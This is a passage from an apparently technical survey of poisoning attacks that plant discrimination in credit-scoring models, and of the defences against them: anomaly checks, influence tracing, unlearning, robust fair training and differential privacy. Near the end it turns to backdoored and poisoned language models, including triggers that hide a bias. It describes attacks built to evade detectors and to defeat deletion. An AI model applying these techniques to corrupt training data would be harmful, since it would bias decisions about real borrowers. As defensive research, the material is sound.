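Suppose an honest lender has 400 single men among 2,000 borrowers. A dishonest lender starts with the same mix and overwrites randomly chosen records so that they describe single men, though a fifth of those records already did.

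| Records overwritten | Single men, dishonest lender | Single men, honest lender | χ² | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (1% of its file) | 416 | 400 | 0.4 | 0.53 |
| 100 (5% of its file) | 480 | 400 | 9.3 | 0.002 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two lenders' customers came from the same population, so a low value is suspicious. Hayes and Ohrimenko found the same pattern on Adult. When the attacker had altered 1 percent of its own file, p-values were between 0.30 and 0.40 whether or not one of the two parties was malicious. Above 5 percent, they fell far below 0.05. (The paper words the decision the wrong way round: it rejects the hypothesis of no difference when p is high and accepts it when p is low.)

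Five percent of one file is 0.5 percent of a ten-party pool, so this check is quite sensitive. But it assumes that honest lenders have similar customers, and it doesn't work on text, where most words are absent from most records. It also produces false alarms. Ten lenders form 45 pairs, so testing 20 attributes takes 900 comparisons, and about 45 of them would have p-values below 0.05 by chance.

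This test would miss an attacker who changes only labels, because the number of single men in the file stays the same. In the ten-lender example, where one lender relabels its 320 single men who repaid as defaulters, comparing the lenders' default rates for single men would make the change obvious (400 of 400 against 80 of 400). But somebody has to think of checking that group, and testing every combination of attributes would produce many more false alarms.

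In the third check, the server trains a model on the records of all parties but one and tests it on the records of the party left out. If that party's labels are false, the model should do badly on them. Hayes and Ohrimenko found a negligible difference between malicious and honest parties when false records made up 1 to 8 percent of the training set. They define the training set as the whole pool, so with ten equal-sized parties, 8 percent would be four fifths of the attacker's file.

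One likely reason is that their attack starts with records that already have the chosen label and overwrites only the attributes, so the other parties' model can still predict those labels about as well as before. That explains the result better at 1 percent than at 8, where the attacker would probably have to change many labels too. The check should work much better in the ten-lender example. A model trained on the nine honest lenders predicts repayment for everybody, which is right for 80 percent of an honest lender's borrowers but only 64 percent of the dishonest lender's. However, it would also be right for only 64 percent of borrowers at an honest bank with a 36 percent default rate. The method also requires training a new model for every party, which can take a lot of computing.

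### Why the poison looks normal

An anomaly detector flags records that differ from the rest. Early poisoning attacks were easy to detect this way because the attackers did not try to hide the false records. *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (2018) found that filtering outliers reduced the damage from the strongest attacks, whose records lay far from genuine ones. Records with flipped labels were harder to detect because their other values were closer to normal.

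Attackers can also build the detector into the attack. Mehrabi and colleagues run a detector on the combined clean and poisoned data to find which values it accepts. Whenever an adjustment moves a false record outside that range, the attack moves the record to the nearest accepted point. The influence attack then refits the detector to data that includes the new poison, so the false records help determine which values it accepts.

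Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging*, tried a standard outlier detector on data poisoned with the non-random anchoring attack, and it found none of the false records. The detector flags records in sparser surroundings than their neighbors, but anchoring puts many false records close to a real person's record that already has many similar neighbors.

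*Towards Fair Classification against Poisoning Attacks* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) tested two filters against F-Attack, which tries to make a model trained with a fairness constraint either inaccurate or unfair. The k-NN filter removes records that are far from their fifth-nearest neighbor with the same label. SEVER measures how each record affects the model's weights during training and removes the records whose effects differ most from the others. The attacker added 10 percent poison to the Adult dataset, keeping each false record within a fixed distance of the center of its labelled class. The table gives accuracy and the equal opportunity difference between men and women.

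| Filter | No attack | False records marked female | False records marked male |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1%, gap 0.038 | 76.8%, gap 0.044 | 79.3%, gap 0.197 |
| k-NN | 79.4%, gap 0.048 | 65.5%, gap 0.049 | 69.5%, gap 0.105 |
| SEVER | 81.2%, gap 0.031 | 77.3%, gap 0.058 | 77.2%, gap 0.057 |

The k-NN filter reduced accuracy on balance, presumably because it removed useful genuine records and left much of the poison. SEVER barely improved accuracy, but it removed most of the gap that the records marked male had created. It therefore partly succeeded against unfairness, although Xu and colleagues emphasize its failures.

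One proposed defence searches each combination of group and label separately. A fabricated record of a single man with a high income who repaid may look ordinary among all repayers but unusual among single men who repaid. The method finds the direction in which a subgroup's records vary most and tries removing the most extreme tenth at either end. It then retrains the model and uses accuracy and fairness on clean validation data to choose which removal to keep. The researchers report better results than existing defences on the Adult and COMPAS datasets, but the method needs clean data to judge the removals.

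### Tracing a gap back to training records

A lender that has measured a gap can ask which training records it depends on. The direct way is to delete some records, retrain the model and measure the gap again, but there are far too many possible sets of records to try. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. For a model with n training records, the effect of deleting record z is approximately

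change in gap ≈ (1 / n) × ∇F · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Solans and colleagues use much the same calculation to design poisoned records. Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on record z with respect to the model's weights, H is the curvature of the training loss, and ∇F is the gradient of the gap.

Gopher, a tool by Pradhan and colleagues, uses these estimates to search for groups of records that share a simple description, such as "female and aged 45 or over". It scores each group by its responsibility:

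responsibility = (gap before deletion − gap after deletion) ÷ gap before deletion

If deleting a group cuts the gap from 0.20 to 0.09, its responsibility is 55 percent. Gopher divides this by the group's share of the training data, so small groups with large effects rank higher. It builds longer descriptions from shorter ones and drops any that cover too few records or do not improve on the shorter ones they combine.

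On German Credit, with age as the protected attribute, women aged 45 or over made up 5 percent of the training data. Deleting them reduced a logistic regression model's gap in favorable predictions by 55.2 percent, although nobody had poisoned the data. Most of the older people in the groups Gopher found were labeled good risks, which led the model to favor older applicants. Those labels could all be correct, so the fact that a group contributes to a gap is a reason to investigate its records rather than evidence that they are false.

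Gopher can also suggest editing records instead of deleting them. Changing those women's records to describe men under 45 would have cut the gap by 42 percent, but it would also have put fictitious people in the training data.

Pradhan and colleagues used influence estimates to look for poисoned records from the anchoring attack, which their outlier detector had missed. They divided the training data into clusters of similar records and ranked the clusters by estimated influence on the gap. The top two clusters contained almost 70 percent of the poisoned records. This is direct evidence that tracing can find discriminatory poison, but they call the result preliminary and don't report how many genuine records those clusters also contained.

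The estimates work best for models like logistic regression. For a small neural network trained on Adult, they greatly understated the effect of deleting groups of records, though Gopher still found some groups that contributed to the gap.

### Would a few different labels have changed the decision?

A refused applicant may care more about the decision on their own application than about the average gap. Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026) look for a training set that differs from the real one in only a few labels but would have changed the model's decision for that person (*Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*). Trying every possible set is impractical because there are about 2.7 × 10³³ ways to choose ten labels from 10,000 records.

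Their method ranks the labels in two ways. The first uses linear regression, in which a prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels:

prediction = z₁y₁ + z₂y₂ + … + zₙyₙ

The weights z depend only on the features of the applicant and of the training records, so a large zᵢ means that changing label yᵢ would strongly affect the decision on the applicant. The second ranking gives priority to training records that activate the same neurons in the network as the applicant. The method averages the two rankings, flips the labels of the top-ranked records, retrains the network and checks whether the decision has changed. The user can restrict the flips to certain records, such as those from the applicant's protected group.

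Kim and colleagues tested the method on more than 1,100 people from seven datasets, allowing it to change at most about 0.1 percent of the labels, or one label in the smaller datasets. On German Credit, an exhaustive search showed that changing one label would have reversed the prediction for 38 of 182 people, and the method found all 38. On the four larger datasets, it found a reversal for 9 to 22 percent of people, usually several times as many as flipping labels at random did. Existing influence methods were too slow for these networks. Even the fastest took nearly an hour per person on a small dataset.

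The data in these experiments was not poisoned. The results show how sensitive decisions can be to a few labels, which can happen even when every label is true. The method could also miss a broad attack. In the ten-lender pool, 0.1 percent of the 20,000 labels is 20. Correcting 20 of the 320 false labels would lower the estimated default risk for single men from 28 to 27.5 percent, still above the 25 percent cut-off.

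### Why a gap does not prove an attack

Chan and Tong urge lenders to monitor fairness measures, since an attack may not show up in overall accuracy. But a lender needs to know what those measures look like without an attack. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, examined 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe, where 15.2 percent of borrowers defaulted within a year. There was no attacker, and the models did not receive sensitive attributes. Logistic regression still had a disparate impact ratio of 0.67 for a marginalized ethnic and socioeconomic group. A neural network ranked borrowers by risk more accurately (an AUC of 0.792, against 0.734 for logistic regression), but its disparate impact ratio was lower, at 0.58.

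A lender that had replaced the first model with the second would have seen the ratio fall by 0.09 on the same records. If a new batch of data had arrived with the new model, the lender could easily have blamed the data for that fall. To separate the two effects, it could train the same type of model on the file with and without the new batch. Even then, a wider gap might only mean that the new batch came from different customers.

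Alcarva found that giving some training records more weight raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered AUC by only 1.1 points. That is encouraging for lenders with inherited bias, but a lender with poisoned data could get a good ratio the same way while leaving the false records in the training data.

### Where a record came from, and what to compare it with

Provenance records describe the origin of each training record, including who supplied it, when it arrived and who labelled it. Pradhan and colleagues suggest combining them with Gopher to expose errors in the groups it finds. In the ten-lender example, "single men" describes 4,000 records, most of them genuine. With a column for the supplier, Gopher could instead find "single men from lender 7", a group of 400 whose removal brings the estimated risk back to 20 percent. This group is only 2 percent of the pool, so the search would need a smaller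 minimum group size than the 5 percent of the training data used in Gopher's main experiments. Provenance also lets a lender remove everything that a dishonest supplier sent. It cannot show that a record is true, because a false record can have accurate provenance.

A lender can check a model against a trusted reference sample, such as its own repayment records. In the ten-lender example, the joint model estimates the risk for single men at 28 percent, but only 20 percent of an honest lender's own 400 single male borrowers defaulted, with a standard error of 2 points. A difference of four standard errors is very unlikely to be chance. If a group made up only 2 percent of the lender's borrowers, the sample would be 40 people and the standard error more than 6 points, so the same 8-point difference would be weak evidence of contamination.

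Trusted records can also help locate the false labels. Pradhan and colleagues describe a tool called DUTI, which looks for the smallest set of changes to the training labels that would make a retrained model predict the trusted records' labels correctly. In the pool, those changes should fall mostly on the dishonest lender's records of single men, though the search could also pick genuine records whose labels affect the same predictions.

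### Retraining without the suspect records

Once a lender has found suspicious records, the safest repair is to remove or correct them and train a new model from scratch. The result depends on how many it found and what it does with them, as the ten-lender pool shows:

| Repair | Single men left in the pool | Marked as defaulters | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,000 | 1,120 | 28.0% |
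| Delete half of the false records | 3,840 | 960 | 25.0% |
| Delete all 320 false records | 3,680 | 800 | 21.7% |
| Delete all single men from the dishonest lender | 3,600 | 720 | 20.0% |
| Restore the true labels | 4,000 | 800 | 20.0% |

Deleting half of the false records leaves single men at the 25 percent cut-off. Even deleting all of them leaves a small bias, because the attacker relabelled real people who repaid, and those people are now missing from the file. Restoring the true labels avoids this, but the lender may not know them. Removing all records of single men supplied by that lender works equally well here and requires less information.

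Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, point out that retraining fails when undetected poison stays in the data, because the new model learns it again. They studied triggers planted in training data and developed a way to edit the trained model when the defender has found only some of the poison. Their edits lowered accuracy by an average of 1.41 percent, compared with 5.68 percent for an earlier method.

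### Editing the model instead

Their method is a form of machine unlearning, which tries to remove the effect of chosen records from a trained model without the expense of full retraining. One common approach trains the model a little further to minimize

β × average loss on the records to keep − (1 − β) × average loss on the records to forget

The first part preserves what the model learned from the good records. The second part, because of its minus sign, pushes the model's predictions away from the labels of the bad records. The setting β, between 0 and 1, balances the two parts.

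In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested unlearning methods on an easy version of the problem. They poisoned 1.5 to 2.5 percent of the training data, then gave each method a complete list of the false records and up to a tenth of the computation used for the original training. None of the methods fully removed the poison across the attacks tested. The table shows accuracy on small photographs after an attack designed to cause as many errors as possible.

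| Repair | 750 poisoned pictures | 1,250 poisoned pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 69.6% |
| Further training on the remaining data | 87.7% | 86.7% |
| SCRUB, an unlearning method | 85.5% | 84.2% |
| Resetting and retraining the last layers | 49.9% | 43.3% |
| Pushing the model away from the poison | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Training from scratch, with the same computation | 89.2% | 89.2% |

Retraining the model from scratch gave the best result for the same effort. The last unlearning method in the table left the model scoring 10 percent, no better than guessing among ten classes.

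Another test by Pawelczyk and colleagues looks more like contamination. They tied an ordinary word to a false answer by changing the labels of 355 film reviews containing the word "Disney" and training the language model GPT-2 on them. None of the unlearning methods removed the effect. They suggest that poison moves a model's weights much further than the same number of ordinary records would, and that a short round of unlearning cannot move them all the way back. A January 2026 revision of the paper still concludes that current methods offer little advantage over retraining.

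Results elsewhere are mixed. *MUBox* (2025) tried to unlearn flipped labels and backdoors from image models, again with the poisoned records already identified, and found that success varied greatly with the attack and the setting. *Learning to Unlearn* (2026) reports successfully removing contaminated records from logistic regression and a small neural network, but on an artificial dataset. Simple models allow firmer guarantees. *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality* (Xie, Zhang and Li, 2026) proves how accurately one can unlearn records from a least-squares model using only the trained model, the records to forget and a small sample of the rest. The error grows with the share of records to forget and with how much they differ from the others, and poisoned records tend to differ in the way that increases it.

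Most lenders have little reason to risk unlearning, because retraining can be quick. Kim and colleagues could retrain a neural network on credit-card default data in about 0.8 seconds. Unlearning would be more useful for a shared model whose members have since left or deleted their records, because those records would no longer be available for retraining.

### When removing records creates a new problem

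Unlearning can change which groups a model treats badly. *Bias-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) planted a false link by adding a red patch to pictures, and some unlearning methods removed the link with little loss of accuracy. The methods had more trouble with a bias that already existed in photographs of faces. Haruna (2026), in *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning*, made image models forget the category "young woman". The models then tended to label young women as old women, so the errors moved to another group of the same sex. Removing poison aimed at single men would raise a similar concern, because nearly all the deleted records would come from one group. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) cites several studies of how such uneven deletions affect fairness.

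An attacker can even plan for the deletion. In *Hidden Poison*, Di, Douglas and colleagues describe an attack that adds two sets of records whose effects nearly cancel out, so the first model behaves normally. The attacker then asks for one set to be removed, and the other takes effect. A bank could do something similar by sending false defaulters under one name and offsetting false repayers under another, then withdrawing the repayers. Complete retraining would not help, because the false defaulters would still be in the file. A lender should therefore measure the gap again after every large deletion, including any made to repair the model.

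### Which methods have faced discriminatory poison

Only the first three rows of the table involve poison meant to create a false link about people or to make a model unfair.

| Method | What it was tested on | Purpose of the poison |
|---|---|---|
| Three simple checks, Hayes and Ohrimenko | Contamination attack, mainly on Adult | A false link |
| Outlier detection and influence ranking, Pradhan and colleagues | Anchoring attack | A wider gap |
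| k-NN and SEVER, Xu and colleagues | F-Attack on Adult | Lower accuracy or unfairness |
| Counterfactual datasets, Kim and colleagues | Seven fairness datasets | No poison |
| Unlearning, Pawelczyk and colleagues | Photographs and film reviews | Errors, chosen wrong answers or a hidden signal |
| Unlearning, *MUBox* | Photographs | Errors or a backdoor |
| Unlearning with part of the poison known, Schoepf and Foster | Models with planted triggers | A backdoor |

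## Which other training methods have been tested against these attacks?

A lender that cannot find every false record can choose a training method that limits the harm from those that remain. Each method requires something the lender may not have, such as a small clean sample or a way of knowing every borrower's group or the share of bad records. Most of the evidence comes from the Adult and COMPAS datasets and from photographs, and very little comes from loan data.

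### Removing the most suspicious part of a subgroup

Xu and colleagues designed Robust Fair Classification (RFC) to withstand F-Attack, which they had also used to test the k-NN and SEVER filters. In F-Attack, the attacker trains a practice model and alternates between two steps:

1. Among all the records the attacker could invent, find the one that the practice model gets most wrong.
2. Adjust the practice model to do better on that record and the clean data, with a penalty if it treats the groups unequally on the clean data.

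After a warm-up period, the attacker adds each record found in the first step to the poisoning data. An older attack called Min-Max works the same way but without the fairness penalty. With the penalty, the attacker finds records that fair models in particular cannot fit. These records are harder to filter out because they lie closer to genuine records with the same label.

RFC, the defence mentioned earlier, tries removing each extreme of every combination of group and label. There are four combinations with two extremes each, so a round requires eight retrainings. RFC then keeps only the removal that gives the best results on clean data.

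The table gives accuracy and the equal opportunity difference between men and women on Adult with a poisoning budget of 0.15. All the models had a fairness constraint with a target difference below 0.05. "Robust optimization" trains for the worst case over possible errors in labels and group membership. FR-Train is the method by Roh and colleagues that compares predictions with clean records.

| Defence | No attack | F-Attack, records marked female | F-Attack, records marked male | F-Attack* |
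|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7%, gap 0.037 | 68.6%, gap 0.047 | 77.5%, gap 0.221 | 78.8%, gap 0.240 |
| SEVER | 81.2%, gap 0.040 | 76.5%, gap 0.048 | 75.5%, gap 0.091 | 76.5%, gap 0.073 |
| Robust optimization | 80.9%, gap 0.042 | 73.8%, gap 0.045 | 76.2%, gap 0.040 | 71.1%, gap 0.045 |
| FR-Train | 80.5%, gap 0.052 | 72.2%, gap 0.038 | 76.4%, gap 0.071 | 77.4%, gap 0.071 |
| RFC | 81.1%, gap 0.041 | 80.0%, gap 0.037 | 79.5%, gap 0.053 | 80.2%, gap 0.055 |

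RFC kept nearly all its accuracy under every version of the attack, and its gap stayed close to the target. One version, F-Attack*, is designed to evade RFC's check for records far from the center of their subgroup, so it keeps every false record within a fixed distance of that center. It did no better than the ordinary attack. However, it was adapted only to the distance check, not to the test on clean data.

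The COMPAS results are less informative because the attacks did little damage there. An undefended model was 65.6 percent accurate without an attack and between 63 and 68 percent accurate under every version of Min-Max and F-Attack.

Xu and colleagues also prove that false records look more suspicious than genuine ones, on average, if they are far enough away. When a subgroup has K genuine records for every false one, the distance between the two centers, in standard deviations, must exceed

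(K + 1) / √(K − 1)

In the ten-lender example, where one lender relabels its 320 single men who repaid as defaulters, the subgroup "single men who defaulted" has 800 genuine records and 320 false ones, so K is 2.5 and the distance must exceed 2.9. The false records describe real men who repaid. If repayers and defaulters were that far apart, a credit model could reach an AUC of about 0.98, but the best undefended model in the Lending Club experiments reached 0.905. The paper argues that false records closer than this have little influence on the model. That seems wrong for a planted link, since these 320 records raise the estimated risk for single men from 20 to 28 percent.

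### Discarding poor fits without discarding a group

Another common remedy needs no clean sample. The lender trains a model, discards the records with the highest loss and trains again. But models often have high loss on small groups too. In *Sample Selection for Fair and Robust Training*, Roh, Whang and colleagues (2021) found that the smallest combination of sex and label in COMPAS had the highest loss throughout training, so this remedy would discard more of its records than any other group's. When they flipped some of the training labels, discarding high-loss records improved accuracy but made the model less fair.

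Their own method adds quotas. In each pass through the data, it does the following:

1. Rank the records by loss, lowest first.
2. Accept records in that order until the number accepted equals the number believed to be clean. Skip any record that would take its combination of group and label over its quota.
3. Train on the accepted records, giving extra weight to any combination that fell short of its quota.
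4. Compare the losses between groups. If the model predicts women who repaid worse than men who repaid, for instance, raise the quota for women who repaid.

The lender has to know each borrower's group and roughly what share of the labels is correct. The experiments assumed this share was known exactly, though the paper says a lender could estimate it.

In the main tests, the researchers flipped 10 percent of the training labels, either across the whole dataset or all within one group, and chose the flips to reduce accuracy. The table shows the results on synthetic data when all the flips were in one group. Disparity here is the largest difference between a group's approval rate and the overall rate, so it is smaller than the gap between two groups.

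| Method | Accuracy | Disparity |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 60.0% | 0.300 |
| Discarding high-loss records | 71.9% | 0.287 |
| Adjusting the mix of groups only | 52.6% | 0.082 |
| Discarding first, then adjusting the mix | 70.4% | 0.067 |
| Discarding with quotas | 72.0% | 0.039 |
| FR-Train, with extra clean data | 70.6% | 0.079 |

On COMPAS, the flips in one group raised the disparity of logistic regression to 0.648, which makes this one of the more relevant tests of discriminatory poisoning even though the attacker was only trying to cause errors. The quota method cut the disparity to 0.024, but its accuracy was only 52.1 percent, and a model that is close to guessing at random will show little disparity between groups. FR-Train did better, with 59.7 percent accuracy and a disparity of 0.045. Its advantage came from the clean data. In a related test with flips across the whole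 dataset, replacing the clean data with equally corrupted data lowered FR-Train's accuracy from 62.0 to 50.2 percent.

The ten-lender example suggests that discarding high-loss records could backfire without quotas. A model that has learned the planted link assigns single men a 28 percent risk of default and everybody else 20 percent. The loss is −ln 0.28 = 1.27 for a single man marked as a defaulter and −ln 0.20 = 1.61 for any other defaulter. If the lender discarded the 320 worst-fitting records, all would be genuine defaulters from other groups. Quotas would counteract this effect, because the model predicts repayment less well for single men than for others and so would train on more single men who repaid. The quotas only work if the lender has named single men as a group to protect.

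*Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts* (2023) adjusts the training data before fair training begins, so that the correlation between group and label is closer to what the lender expects among future applicants. This improved accuracy at a similar level of fairness when 10 percent of one group's labels were flipped in synthetic data, but the paper calls the result preliminary.

### Helping small groups can help the attacker

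Some training methods try to protect small groups without knowing who belongs to them. Just Train Twice, for example, trains a first model, treats the records that model misclassifies as likely members of small groups, and repeats those records when training a second model. Poisoned records are also hard to fit, so the method repeats them too.

Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Like Oil and Water*, tested methods that give some training records extra weight. They used photographs of birds and faces, poisoned 1 or 2 percent of the training set, and tried three attacks, including one that targets a whole subpopulation. Two of the methods selected 98 to 100 percent of the poisoned records for extra weight, compared with 93 to 97 percent of the genuine records from the smallest group. In the worst case, the extra weight raised an attack's success rate from 0 to over 97 percent.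 They also proved that, under some assumptions, loss alone cannot distinguish poisoned records from genuine minority records.

Filters that remove poison also removed minority records, which in one test reduced accuracy for the worst-off group from 55 to 41 percent. Combining the two kinds of method did not solve the problem. A filter strict enough to stop the attack left too few minority records to help, and a looser one left enough poison for the other method to amplify.

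RFC and the quota method avoid some of this by using each person's recorded group instead of inferring it from the loss. However, an attacker can add false records to the smallest group, as in the attacks on fairness constraints, or falsify the group recorded for a person.

### A guarantee when the recorded groups are false

Changing people's recorded groups can make a discriminatory model look fair. Suppose a model approves 540 of 900 applicants in group A (60 percent) and 40 of 100 in group B (40 percent), a disparate impact ratio of 0.67. An attacker changes the recorded group of 20 refused applicants from B to A. The records now show 540 approvals among 920 people in group A (59 percent) and 40 among 80 in group B (50 percent). The measured ratio rises to 0.85, so changing 2 percent of the records makes a model that fails the four-fifths rule appear to pass it.

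Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2021), in *Fair Classification with Adversarial Perturbations*, studied an attacker who knows the training method and can change the protected attribute in any share α of the records. Their defence trains the model under two constraints. The first is an ordinary limit on the ratio, loosened slightly so that the tampering doesn't rule out the best fair model. The second requires the model to approve a minimum number of people from every group, because a few false entries could greatly change a group's measured approval rate if it had only a handful of approvals.

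The lender must know α, or at least an upper limit on it. It also needs a number λ such that, under the best fair model, the approved members of each group make up at least a share λ of all applicants. Given enough data, the trained model's error rate is then at most about 2α above that of the best fair model, and its true ratio is at least about

τ − 8ατ / (λ − 2α)

where τ is the ratio the lender wanted. The proof also covers an attacker who changes labels and features, so it applies to contamination attacks. This comes close to a certificate of fairness under a bounded number of false records. (Fairis, by Trivedi and colleagues, also comes with a proof, but it limits one lender's influence on a shared model and says nothing about the resulting gap.)

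In practice the guarantee is weak. If a group makes up 20 percent of applicants and the best fair model approves half of them, λ is 0.1. If the lender wants a ratio of 0.8, the guaranteed ratio is 0.73 when the attacker can change 0.1 percent of the records, 0.44 at 0.5 percent, and zero at 1 percent. The paper offers a tighter version for lenders who know more about each group. It also proves that no method can improve on the guarantee by more than a constant factor without losing accuracy, a result similar to the lower bounds of Konstantinov and Lampert. But the constant is large, so the true limit could be much better than these figures.

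The method did better in experiments than guaranteed. On COMPAS, Celis and colleagues changed the recorded sex of 3.5 percent of people, choosing those whose removal would most mislead a fairness constraint. They tried two versions of this attack and set a target ratio of 0.9. An unconstrained model had a ratio of 0.80 and 67 percent accuracy. Their method reached ratios of 0.92 and 0.91, with accuracy of 60 and 61 percent. Other methods were competitive. For example, the equalized odds method of Hardt and colleagues had a ratio of 0.87 and 65 percent accuracy under the first attack, but 0.83 and 58 percent under the second.

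### Learning the discrimination in order to remove it

Deleting the protected attribute often fails because the model still learns the planted discrimination through proxies for that attribute. *Resilience of Supervised Learning Algorithms to Discriminatory Poisoning of Training Data* (Grabowicz and Perello, 2021) recommends training with the attribute and then removing its influence.

*Learning from Discriminatory Training Data* (Grabowicz, Perello and Takatsu, 2019) explains the idea with loan interest rates. In its example, a fair rate is 10 percent minus an adjustment for salary, but biased clerks add one point for applicants from one group and subtract one point for everybody else. A model trained with the group as an input learns to make the same one-point changes. If the group is left out, the model uses correlated inputs in its place. For example, if half the applicants live in each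 of two districts, the groups are equally large, and the correlation between group and district is 0.6, the model adds 0.6 points to rates in one district and subtracts 0.6 points in the other.

The method keeps the first model. It computes each applicant's rate as if they belonged to one group, then the other, and averages the two using the weights that best fit the training data. In this example, the added and subtracted points cancel out, the district has no effect, and the salary adjustment is unchanged. The lender needs to know the borrowers' groups during training, but not the applicant's group when it makes a decision.

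This would work well on the ten-lender pool. Single men make up a fifth of the pool, so the best-fitting weights replace the two risk estimates with one, 0.2 × 28 + 0.8 × 20 = 21.6 percent. That is below the 25 percent cut-off, so a single man with ordinary finances would again be approved for the loan.

The proof covers only discrimination that adds a fixed amount for each group, regardless of the person's other features. An attacker who relabeled only high-income single men would break that assumption. The averaged model would still treat two people with the same finances alike, but it would overestimate the risk for everyone with a high income. If the attacker tied defaults to a district instead of to single men directly, averaging over marital status would not remove that link.

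To compare methods, Grabowicz and colleagues define resilience as

resilience = (loss of an ordinary model trained on clean data) ÷ (loss of the tested method trained on discriminatory data)

Both losses are measured on clean data, so a method scores 1 if the tampering does not harm it. On synthetic data in which the labels discriminated directly, the averaging method stayed resilient as the correlation between the group and a legitimate feature grew, while dropping the group attribute became less resilient. Several fairness methods also did badly on data with no discrimination, because they forced equal outcomes where a legitimate feature explained the difference. The averaging method behaved like ordinary training in that case.

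The most direct test of poisoning used a neural network that sorted photographs of celebrities by hair color. The researchers relabeled half of the blond men in the training set as not blond, which changed about one label in eight. An ordinary network trained on these labels made many errors on blond men. For the averaging method, the researchers added colored boxes to the corners of each picture to mark the person's sex, then ran each test picture through the network once with each kind of box and averaged the answers. This brought the loss close to that of a network trained on correct labels. The equalized odds method further narrowed the gap between men and women in the rate of "blond" predictions, but it had the highest loss of all, especially for blond men and women.

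The boxes had to be about 10 pixels wide in pictures 128 pixels across. With smaller boxes, the network apparently relied more on faces and hair to identify men, and averaging removed less of the bias. A lender using this method would need to check that its model gets this information from the protected attribute's column and not from proxies. On German Credit and COMPAS, which had no planted bias, the method performed about as well as dropping the protected attribute.

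### Limiting what any one record can do

Differential privacy was designed to protect the people in a dataset. A training method has this property if changing one record has little effect on the resulting model. The training must be partly random, and changing one record may change the probability of any given result by at most a factor of e^b, where b is a privacy setting. At b = 0.1, one record can raise a probability by at most about 10.5 percent.

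The same property limits what an attacker can do. One common version caps each record's pull on the model's weights and then adds noise. According to *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), this can weaken poisoning because poisoned records tend to pull harder than clean ones and in a different direction. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, give a guarantee. Let the attacker's cost be a measure, never negative, of how far the trained model is from what the attacker wants, averaged over the randomness in training. If the attacker changes k records, then

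cost after the attack ≥ e^(−kb) × cost before the attack

At b = 0.1, the attacker needs at least 7 records to halve the attacker's cost and 47 to cut it to a hundredth. That is useful protection against a few forged loans, but the ten-lender attack changes 320 labels. b would have to be about 0.0022 to guarantee that 320 changes could at most halve the attacker's cost. The standard way to release a count, such as the number of single men who defaulted, would then add noise with a typical size of 1/b, or about 460, which is larger than the number of labels the attack changes.

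Ma and colleagues also designed attacks for an attacker who knows the private training method and the kind of noise it adds, but not the random numbers themselves. The attacks grew stronger as the number of altered records rose from 20 to 100. In one test on 310 orthopedic patients, the attacker tried to make a model classify a small cluster of abnormal cases as normal, which resembles an attack on a subgroup of borrowers. The attack succeeded with b = 0.1 against both privacy methods they tried. Still, the private models resisted better than the theory guaranteed, which could mean that the bound is loose or that stronger attacks exist.

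Private training can also harm the people whom contamination attacks are likely to target. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2019) reports that it reduced accuracy much more for underrepresented groups. A private model that identified gender from photographs was much less accurate on Black faces than on white ones, and the gap was wider than without privacy. Capping and noise affect these groups more because they have few records, each of which must influence the model strongly for it to learn about them. The survey *SoK* (2023) cites work that found the same problem even when the groups were only slightly unequal in size and the privacy settings were loose.

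*The Impact of Differential Privacy on Group Disparity Mitigation* (2022) reports that differential privacy made ordinary training less fair, but improved fairness on four of five datasets when the training also focused on the group with the highest loss. This combination is a possible remedy, but it may be risky on poisoned data, because false records in a small group would raise that group's loss and cause the training to focus on it.

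### Which attackers knew about the defence

The table below omits Chan and Tong's 2025 attack because they left tests against robust defences to future work. Only the experiments on RFC and differential privacy included attackers who had adapted to the defence.

| Defence | What the lender must know | Attack tested | Result | Did the attacker know of the defence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFC, Xu and colleagues | Protected attribute, clean sample | F-Attack, budget of 0.15, Adult | At least 79.5% accuracy, gap of at most 0.055 | In part, in F-Attack* |
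| Discarding with quotas, Roh and colleagues | Protected attribute, share of correct labels | 10% of labels flipped, all in one group, COMPAS | Disparity cut from 0.648 to 0.024, but only 52% accuracy | No |
| Stable fairness constraint, Celis and colleagues | Limit on the share of false records, minimum approvals per group | Recorded sex changed for 3.5% of people, COMPAS | Ratio of 0.91 to 0.92, accuracy 6 to 7 points below an unconstrained model | In the proof, but not in the experiments |
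| Averaging over groups, Grabowicz and Perello | Protected attribute during training | Half of blond men relabeled, photographs | Loss close to that of a model trained on correct labels | No |
| Differential privacy, Ma and colleagues | A limit on the number of false records, to choose the privacy setting | Altered features or labels, medical and wine data | Attacks succeeded once they altered enough records | Yes |

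## Can language models be given hidden biases in the same way?

Researchers have planted biases about social groups in text classifiers, in models that answer questions about pictures, and in systems that search for documents before answering. These attacks resemble the ones on credit data, but false material can enter at more points, the bias may appear in the wording of an answer, and a trigger can hide it from an audit.

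### Where the untrusted text comes from

A credit-scoring model usually learns from one file of records. A language model takes in text at several stages, and nobody fully checks any of them:

- In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection, mostly from the web, where anybody can publish.
- In fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on a much smaller set of example requests and answers, some of which may come from outside contractors.
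- In retrieval, a search program finds documents related to a question and gives them to the finished model along with it. Tampering with these documents changes the answers without any training. Researchers call this poisoning too, although it alters the model's input.

Bias is also harder to measure in text. A language model could recommend the same decision for two applicants but describe one of them with more suspicion, and none of the four measures used for credit models would detect this. Researchers instead count words from a list of stereotypes or use a second language model to score the tone.

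### A gap that appears only with a trigger

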